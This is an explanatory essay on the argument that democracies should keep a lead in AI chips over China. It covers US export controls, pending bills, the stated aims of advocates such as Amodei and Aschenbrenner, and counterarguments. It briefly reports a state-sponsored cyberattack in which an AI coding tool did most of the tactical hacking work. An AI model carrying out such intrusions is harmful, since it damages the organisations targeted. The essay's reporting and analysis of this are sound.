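# The Defensive-Lead Argument for Chip Export Controls and the AI Race

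## The argument, the chips and the rules

Some AI developers and US officials argue that democracies should stay ahead of China in computing power, so that defences against dangerous AI exist before rivals or criminals can carry out the attacks they guard against. They use this defensive-lead argument to justify fast AI development at home and export controls, which are government rules that ban or require a licence for selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services abroad. Critics reply that other countries cannot tell a lead held for defence from one held for war, and that trying to stay ahead speeds up an arms race and undermines cooperation with China.

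The advocates' argument is easiest to see in computer security. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the software's owners fix them, but it can equally help intruders exploit them. If the owners get such a model a year before the intruders do, they have a year to make repairs. People disagree about whether chip policy can provide that year and what drawbacks that would have.

In this debate, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which in practice means advanced chips. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given time.

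### Why the dispute is about chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training consists mostly of adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each ran at about 400 trillion operations per second, so a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. The largest training runs have grown since then.

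Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, but the computation continues for as long as people use the model, because each answer needs new passes through the parameters. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model at once. This matters for defence because searching a whole country's software for flaws would take many copies.

Only a few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. The factories depend on machines from a few toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.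 A government that can restrict any one of these steps can therefore limit the supply of finished chips.

US export rules also apply to the foreign firms. The foreign direct product rule can cover an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. The US government still prefers allied governments to pass matching rules, partly because those governments license and police their own toolmakers.

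This hold on supply may not last. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a study based on dozens of interviews about US policy on AI exports. It described the American advantage in leading-edge compute as stable for now and Chinese yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as low. But it also said that the advantage depends on current economic conditions, and warned that any forecast of Chinese chipmaking is highly uncertain.

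### US controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making advanced chips, to anyone in China. The original rules restricted chips based on both their processing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly.

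In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. The new rule took effect on 17 November, kept the China-wide licensing and changed the parameters that decide which chips need a licence, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more were controlled, and exporters had to notify BIS about some chips just below that threshold. To stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign branches, BIS also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

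The most ambitious measure came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, was meant to bring advanced chips under licensing worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the rule gave the aim as limiting the unchecked spread of whatever were the most advanced models and the largest clusters "at any given time". This wording closely fits the defensive-lead argument, because it describes a delay that moves with the frontier and allows older technology to spread.

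The rule never took full effect. Most of its requirements were due to apply to exporters from 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, amid protests from industry and US allies, according to a client note from another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026.

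US policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government took 25% of the proceeds. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the charge as a tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets the other terms. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip, but it now decides case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which controls begin.

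The conditions require an independent American laboratory to test samples of each shipment in the US. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers. American buyers can also get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the case-by-case policy does not cover. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the US, which is a much weaker goal than preserving a wide lead.

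The latest rule deals with chips that never enter China. A Chinese developer can rent time on a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and train a model there over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) presents the rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold,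 far fewer than are used to train frontier models. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the chips between them.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though it exempts many US-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, so US policy again controls chips but not finished models.

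### The bills in Congress

BIS can reverse its own rules, as the record since 2025 shows, and Congress is close to writing some limits into law. Three bills are travelling with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

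- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make exporters keep track of advanced AI chips after they leave the US, either by following each chip's location or by checking stocks, so that diverted chips come to light.
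- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate version the same month (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing immediately called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval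 the negotiators needed. As of 4 December they had not released the final text. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it, so none of the three bills is law.

### Compute lead, model lead, military lead

"The lead" can mean three different things, though people on both sides of the debate talk about it as one. A compute lead is one country's advantage in the amount and quality of its AI chips, and is most naturally stated as a ratio. A model lead is how many months one country's best models are ahead of another's. A military lead is an advantage in how armed forces and intelligence services use AI.

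Simple arithmetic shows how a lead in compute might become a lead in time. Suppose that two countries use their chips equally well, that one has R times the compute of the other, and that each country's effective compute, counting both new chips and better methods, grows by a factor of G every year. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after log R ÷ log G years. With a fivefold compute lead, that is a little over eight months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about fourteen months if it grows fourfold. These numbers are only illustrations, but in general the same ratio of chips gives a shorter lead when progress is faster.

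A large lead in compute can come with only a small lead in models, so the two are less closely linked than the formula suggests. A follower can put most of its chips into one project while the leader spreads its own over many companies and products. It can also steal a model's weights or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities at much less cost than developing them from scratch.

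A military lead also depends on whether armed forces buy AI systems, have the data to adapt them and train people to use them. A country with the best models could still be slow to buy them for its military, and many military tasks run on older models and modest hardware. Still, the same chips can train a model to repair software or to plan air strikes, and export controls aim at both uses. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models with "military and civilian purposes".

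The defensive-lead argument is about time, so it depends on a lead in models. Export controls act on compute, and a rival government has most reason to fear a military lead. Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these three kinds of lead.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models.
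2. They later diffuse, which means that they spread from the first developer to others as they become cheaper, as others copy them or as someone releases them.
3. Export controls lengthen the interval between first appearance and spread.
4. The leading country uses the interval to build defences and to share them.
5. The gain from those defences outweighs the harm that racing and mistrust do.

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Some buffer exists even without export controls, because copying takes time. The case for controls therefore depends on the extra months they add, and on defensive work in those months that nobody would otherwise have finished in time.

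Dated test results can settle most of premises 1 and 2. Evaluators give successive models the same task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record which model succeeds first and when. They also record the first success by a cheap model or an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The time between the two successes is the buffer for that task. If a dangerous capability appeared first in a small specialised model, that would count against premise 1, and limits on large clusters would do little about it.

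The evidence for premise 3, that controls lengthen the interval, consists of chip counts, comparisons of American and Chinese models over time, and records of evasion. Some evasion is certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Smuggling weakens a control but doesn't show that it has no effect. The harder problem is that nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips. In the Carnegie Endowment study, opponents of tight controls point to commercial satellites, where American export restrictions may have helped foreign competitors grow. If the same happens with chips, a control could lengthen the interval for some years and then shorten it.

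Chip controls restrict developers who need large clusters. A criminal needs only a finished model, so the controls delay criminals only to the extent that they delay the developers whose models criminals would download, rent or steal.

Premise 4 is about conduct, and the evidence for it is what developers and governments have done with early access to a powerful model: who received it, what flaws they found and how many repairs reached users. The premise also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, given the same technology and resources. If a flaw takes an hour to find and a year to repair on every machine, a few extra months may protect very little.

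No measurement will settle premise 5, because judging it means weighing unlike things against each other. Formal models of races, Cold War history and the record of talks between Washington and Beijing all bear on it. So does the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe and lead it to respond. People's views also depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to progress. The Carnegie Endowment found that people who expect sudden breakthroughs soon may think any measure that holds a rival back is worth trying, however brief its effect. Those who expect AI to change the world over decades see less value in a short delay and worry more about lost markets and partners. The study also describes a two-way race that already gives the US and China growing incentives to cut corners. Supporters of control take this as a reason to keep third countries from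 joining the race, but a critic can take it as a reason to doubt that the leading country will use its lead for defence.

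## What advocates say the lead is for

The narrowest form of the defensive-lead argument is that a lead provides time to build defences. Few advocates argue only that. In speeches, essays and submissions to government since 2022, they have also wanted a lead to make AI systems themselves safe, gain military superiority, prevent governments from using AI to repress people, and bargain with Beijing. Most of their texts combine several of these purposes. However, a lead long enough for one purpose may be too short for another, and some of the purposes compete.

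### The White House changes its aim

The US used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech he gave on 16 September, three weeks before the first broad chip controls. He said the US had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

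Sullivan's reasons concerned national power in general. He expected advances in computing to drive military modernisation, science and economic growth. He also cited that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could both keep technology out of the wrong hands and harm adversaries, and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". He briefly mentioned that competitors might use American technology for repression. He did not mention gaining time to prepare for dangerous AI models, but few officials were discussing them then, about ten weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The policy began as a search for technological and military advantage, and the defensive argument came later as a further reason for existing controls.

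Two weeks after Sullivan's speech, Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy on his staff, presented its main points as the administration's strategy at an event whose transcript Brookings (2022) published. By December 2025 Chhabra was head of national security at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, he criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly and repeated Sullivan's phrase, urging the US and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", now in AI and everything AI might transform.

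Chhabra did offer a defensive case, based on attacks that Anthropic had discovered in September 2025. Anthropic believed a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to target about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. Chhabra told the senators that the answer was better AI for defence, but he treated the episode as one example of a wider contest. He wrote that a Chinese Communist Party that reached parity in AI would have "transformative advantages" across national security, and that those advantages had to be America's. On this view, defence is one benefit of leading in AI, along with better intelligence and stronger armed forces.

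### Superiority as a route to safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold case for a lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people. He argues that if billions of automated scientists compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in AI would put a country decades ahead in weapons.

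Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead of decades matters in war. By his account, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead in superintelligence could be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them before a rival used them.

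He wants this superiority partly for safety. He argues that with a two-year lead, the US could slow down for six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. Researchers have tested this claim with formal models of racing. He doubts that any treaty would hold in a close race, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Under his plan, once the US was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal in which it promised not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

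Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar sequence that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. That would give it a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits as the carrot. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the US shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing with the democracies than to "fight a superior foe".

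In this kind of bargain, the weaker side would accept the other's predominance in return for benefits, rather than negotiate limits that bind both sides equally, as in an arms treaty. Amodei hoped that the democracies might turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", and called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What Amodei wrote about China in 2025

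The phrase "durable advantage" appeared again in January 2025 in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones in some respects at a lower cost. Amodei argued that this made the controls more important. He expected AI that outperformed almost everyone at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. He thought smugglers might bring tens of thousands of chips into China but would struggle to hide millions. He therefore argued that the controls could determine whether the world would be unipolar, with only the US and its allies having such AI, or bipolar, with China having it too.

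Amodei argued that parity in AI would not be enough to prevent domination, because it would not bring parity in power. China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a larger industrial base, so it might turn equal AI into a commanding overall lead. In the unipolar world, AI systems could help to build better AI systems, so there was "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would become a durable one. He wanted policy to make the unipolar world more likely.

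In a footnote to the words "durable advantage", he wrote that the goal was to prevent China from gaining "military dominance", not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

The footnote states a more modest aim than the sentence it explains, which leads into the hope of a "commanding and long-lasting" American and allied lead in world affairs generally. The two are consistent if no stable balance is possible, because somebody will then dominate, and the US and its allies can prevent Chinese dominance only by getting ahead and staying there. Someone who thinks two equally equipped powers could deter each other, as the US and the Soviet Union did, can share the footnote's aim and still find the proposed lead far larger than necessary. Amodei gives reasons for expecting instability, but they are predictions about how two governments would use a technology that neither yet had.

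Amodei also wanted a lead for safety reasons. Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked him how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. Amodei replied that he was still worried about a race. If the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward because the technology had so much economic and military value.

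### Cyber defence and drones in 2026

In Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, preventing repression became the main theme of the section on using AI to seize power. He argues that dictators now need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Armed drones and automated surveillance would remove that limit. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious risk because it combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

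In the same essay, Amodei considers the objection that countermeasures would be enough, since drones can fight drones and cyber defence can improve along with attack. He replies that countermeasures will work only if comparably powerful AI produces them, so their success depends on the balance of power in AI. If he is right, a country cannot build these defences without joining the wider AI competition, because models that repair networks and models that plan attacks are part of the same race. He concludes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and he hopes that a dominant coalition could also contain them.

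Even with the powerful AI they need, defenders may fail. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that people should have limited expectations of defence against biological attack, because pathogens spread by themselves while vaccination takes organisation. He is more hopeful about computer security. His account implies that extra time would help some defenders much more than others.

Amodei sets limits on what democracies may do with their lead. He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can turn against it. Most of these limits protect a country's own citizens. For conduct abroad, he proposes an international taboo on "certain types" of offensive use of autonomous weapons, but he doesn't specify which types.

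In *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for the year 2028, Anthropic wrote that the US and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling and Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres, and curb distillation. This lead would be in models, and Anthropic expects a lead in compute to produce it. The company put the existing model lead at several months or more.

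The paper gives all five purposes. Its case for defence rests on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026. It argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. In the favourable scenario, China doesn't have similar models until 2029 or 2030, and security staff in democracies use AI to close off routes of attack in the meantime. Anthropic also expects the lead to deter aggression, reduce the pressure on developers to skip safety precautions, and make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights with AI. The lead would also give the United States leverage over China on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

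Yet when Anthropic explains what the extra time is for, it says the lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules and norms for frontier AI, and does not name defences. The lead in this scenario also does not shrink once the repairs are done. It is still growing in 2028, and Anthropic counts that as part of the success.

The following month Amodei described the coalition's work in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. For mutual defence, he wanted them to produce enough AI-led cyber defences, AI-powered drones and secret computing capacity for government use, and to share intelligence that AI helps to collect. He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses running in a data centre, with 10 million working on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. He wrote that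 a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

In this essay, "defence" means the whole of national defence, including weapons that can also attack. Listing drones beside cyber defence does not reveal an aggressive plan, since Ukraine has used drones to defend itself and alliances ordinarily call their weapons defensive. But the best-known advocate of the defensive-lead argument is asking for a good deal more than the software repairs that may attract some of its supporters.

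### Different purposes need different leads

The table shows what each purpose would require. The last column lists texts that argue plainly for that purpose, though most also argue for others.

| Purpose | What the lead must provide | Argued plainly by |
|---|---|---|
| Time for defences | A period in which defenders have a capability that attackers lack | Anthropic |
| Time for safety work | Months that the leader can afford to lose by slowing down | Situational Awareness, Anthropic |
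| Military superiority | Better weapons and intelligence for as long as the rivalry lasts | Sullivan, Situational Awareness, Amodei in 2024, Amodei in June 2026 |
| Prevention of AI-run repression | A limit on how capable a repressive government's AI becomes | Amodei in January 2026, Chhabra, Anthropic |
| Bargaining power | A lead so large and visible that the other side prefers a deal | Situational Awareness, Amodei in 2024, Anthropic |

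Buying time for defences is the only one of these aims with a natural stopping point. Once a system's owners have fixed the flaws that a new model can find, it matters much less if an attacker gets the same model. The next model may start the problem again, but each round has an end. Military superiority has no such stopping point because it means staying ahead, and every improvement by the rival is a reason to move further ahead.

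A country that pauses for six months to test its systems for safety loses six months of its lead, and with it some military superiority and bargaining power. Aschenbrenner accepts this and writes that the country could "cash in" part of the lead, but its generals and diplomats might not agree to give that part up. Anyone who wants both a pause and the largest possible advantage has to say which takes priority.

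The argument about repression has a different weakness, which is that a government can watch its citizens with any model good enough for the job, even if the US has a better one. Anthropic reports that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Export controls could therefore delay AI-run repression inside China by as long as they delay Chinese AI, perhaps a year or two on Anthropic's figures. To prevent it altogether, the US and its allies would have to deny China better models permanently or use their lead to win political concessions. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in January 2026, when he wrote that even a balance between well-armed powers would leave each free to repress its own people.

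A lead can still protect people outside China, for instance by making conquest harder or by giving other countries an alternative to Chinese surveillance equipment. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it resembles the military argument more than the argument about buying time.

### What the texts can reveal about intent

Critics doubt that defence is the real purpose. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose essay *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues that the coalition strategy goes against US security interests, reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He doesn't name them, so the remark is weak evidence about anyone in particular. The left-wing American magazine Current Affairs objected to Amodei's January essay on different grounds. It called his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic and warned that he was handing great power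 to the American military.

The published texts show the reasons advocates were willing to give, and the emphasis depends on the audience. Chhabra stressed American dominance to senators who oversee policy towards East Asia. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened a March 2025 submission to the Trump administration with a line about America's "global dominance" from the president's own executive order. Omissions are harder to interpret. Sullivan may have left out defences against AI because he had no interest in them, or because nobody had yet shown him a model that made them necessary.

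The policies people request are better evidence of their intentions than their stated purposes, especially when those policies would work against their own interests. In the essay that calls for denying chips to adversaries, Amodei also proposes that outside experts test every frontier model for dangers in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the US government have the power to block a release. Those rules would slow Anthropic as well as its competitors. His support for them suggests that he does mean to use some of the lead for safety, although large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

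Neither Anthropic's paper nor Amodei's June essay says how much repair would be enough for the controls to end, though one would expect supporters to say so if the controls exist to buy time for defences. The conditions Amodei does give are political. The coalition would admit countries that meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. This fits a long contest between systems of government better than it fits a temporary delay.

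Advocates' statements cannot show what a government would do with a lead. Amodei can oppose mass surveillance, but he does not command the armed forces that would use the technology, and he acknowledges that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. Sullivan left office in January 2025, and his successors were free to use the controls for other purposes. By the end of that year, those purposes included collecting a share of Nvidia's sales to China.

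### The case for selling chips to China

Other Americans who want their country to lead reach nearly the opposite conclusion about chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in Taipei in May 2025 that export controls had failed. He said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half. Two months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the US should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology, but not the best ones.

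Much of the reasoning depends on software. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and most use Nvidia's tools, so switching suppliers means rewriting and retesting much of it. While Chinese developers can buy American chips, they have little reason to switch, so Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, earns less and has fewer outside programmers improving its products. A ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and it could use the revenue and experience to compete elsewhere, perhaps offering Chinese models with its chips. Chip sales to China would help pay for American research, and China's dependence on them would give it something to lose in a crisis.

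This view deserves more respect than its opponents usually give it. It addresses the risk that controls lengthen the American lead for a few years and then shorten it. It also preserves leverage that a ban uses up, because the US can threaten to stop selling chips only while it is still selling them.

The two sides agree on much of this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting American AI systems around the world, and Chhabra praised that policy to the Senate. OpenAI took a similar position in the March 2025 submission, which Lehane (2025) signed as vice president for global affairs. The company wanted to put more countries in the diffusion rule's top tier and abolish the limits on how much compute they could buy, while still barring China. The two sides disagree about whether to sell to China too.

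In January 2026 Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that an American company had made the missile casings. The comparison assumes that AI chips are like weapons, which opponents of the controls dispute. His argument about timing is stronger. He writes that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years. Any benefit from making China dependent on American technology might take a decade to appear, while chips sold today could train a model next year. People who expect slower AI progress have less reason to accept this argument.

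People also disagree about whether China would come to depend on American chips. Chhabra told the Senate that the Communist Party wants other countries to depend on China and would use American chips only until its own were ready. He compared this to the competition over 5G mobile networks, in which he said China filled gaps in its technology until subsidised Chinese suppliers could crowd out foreign ones. Anthropic adds that Beijing began its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, the US would supply compute and get little dependence in return, though this is the view of one person, who wants the chips and so is not neutral.

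The current US compromise allows sales of the H200 but not Blackwell chips, and fully satisfies neither side. Feith, a former White House official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress in June 2026 that recent policy had not done enough to preserve America's advantage in compute.

### Who gains from the race

Nearly every company in this debate has money at stake. Nvidia has the most obvious interest because it sells the chips. Developers of AI models benefit when their Chinese competitors have less compute, and they would also benefit if Congress outlawed copying their models. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to the company's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI-focused investment fund, which manages more than $1.5 billion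 according to course notes from Aalborg University.

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China in AI was "not wide and is narrowing". It used this claim to argue not only for export controls but also for the right to train models on copyrighted material and for federal protection from state AI laws. State legislators had by then introduced 781 AI bills. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI mentioned China, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly asked for regulation. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Invokes Chinese Competition in Call for Lighter AI Regulations* described looser rules as the company's main aim.

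In a second submission that October, OpenAI asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, faster permits, and wider tax credits that would cover AI data centres, because China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the US only 51 (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI was then planning to invest more than $400 billion over three years in nearly seven gigawatts of its own data centres.

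These requests relate to the lead in different ways. More electricity contributes directly by letting American companies run more chips. The copyright request matters to the lead only if courts or Congress would otherwise restrict American developers' training data while Chinese developers kept using the same material. The effect of the state laws depends on what each one requires. A rule that makes developers test a model before release may delay the release by a few weeks, but people who want a lead for the sake of safety should be willing to accept that delay.

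OpenAI came closer to the defensive argument in a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China. It alleged that DeepSeek was still copying its models through distillation, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI also warned that copies often lack the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in biology and chemistry easier, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports. A ban on distillation would protect OpenAI's income and might also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

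Supporters of controls can fairly reply that a company's motive for making an argument does not refute it. If Chinese hackers would use a powerful model against American hospitals, they would do so whether or not Anthropic profits from the warning. Likewise, Nvidia's claim that bans help Huawei could be true even though Nvidia wants the sales. The companies' interests also lead them to different positions. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the proposals that four of them sent to the White House that spring and found real differences, including over how to thwart China. OpenAI used the race to argue against state rules, while Anthropic later supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures.

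Anthropic also says it has given up income. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. He gave no figure for the loss. The ban may also protect Anthropic's products, since some excluded customers might have tried to copy them.

A company's motives matter most when outsiders have to take its word. Anyone can compare published chip specifications or test a released model, but only the developers know what their unreleased models can do and which accounts they suspect of distillation, and they have an interest in how alarming their answers sound. Claims about Beijing's intentions fall somewhere between, because outsiders have some evidence about them. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the US should assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort to build artificial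 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee, in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), that Chinese policymakers were aiming to put AI to use, not to build AGI. Individual Chinese companies may still pursue it. If Chan is right about the government, the all-out state effort that Aschenbrenner told Americans to prepare for had not begun almost two years later.

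## How a compute lead could buy time for defenders

Advocates who say that chip controls buy time assume that a rival with fewer chips will build a dangerous model later. *China's own Mythos is coming*, a Financial Times opinion article from spring 2026, argued that China's models would trail "by years, not months" without American and allied technology, and that tighter export controls would give the US time to shore up its defences. The time gained by cutting a rival's chip supply depends on how fast the cost of building the same model falls, and estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

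### Why capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how such falling costs affect who gets new capabilities and when.

The model follows money through two steps. A developer spends i dollars on computing for a training run. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then determines how good a model those operations produce. Putting the steps together gives

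p = f_a(f_h(i))

where p is performance, meaning something directly measurable such as how accurately the model predicts text. Both functions improve over time. Chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field. If better methods also cut the necessary operations to a quarter, a training run that costs $60 million this year would cost about $10 million next year.

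This has two effects at once. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

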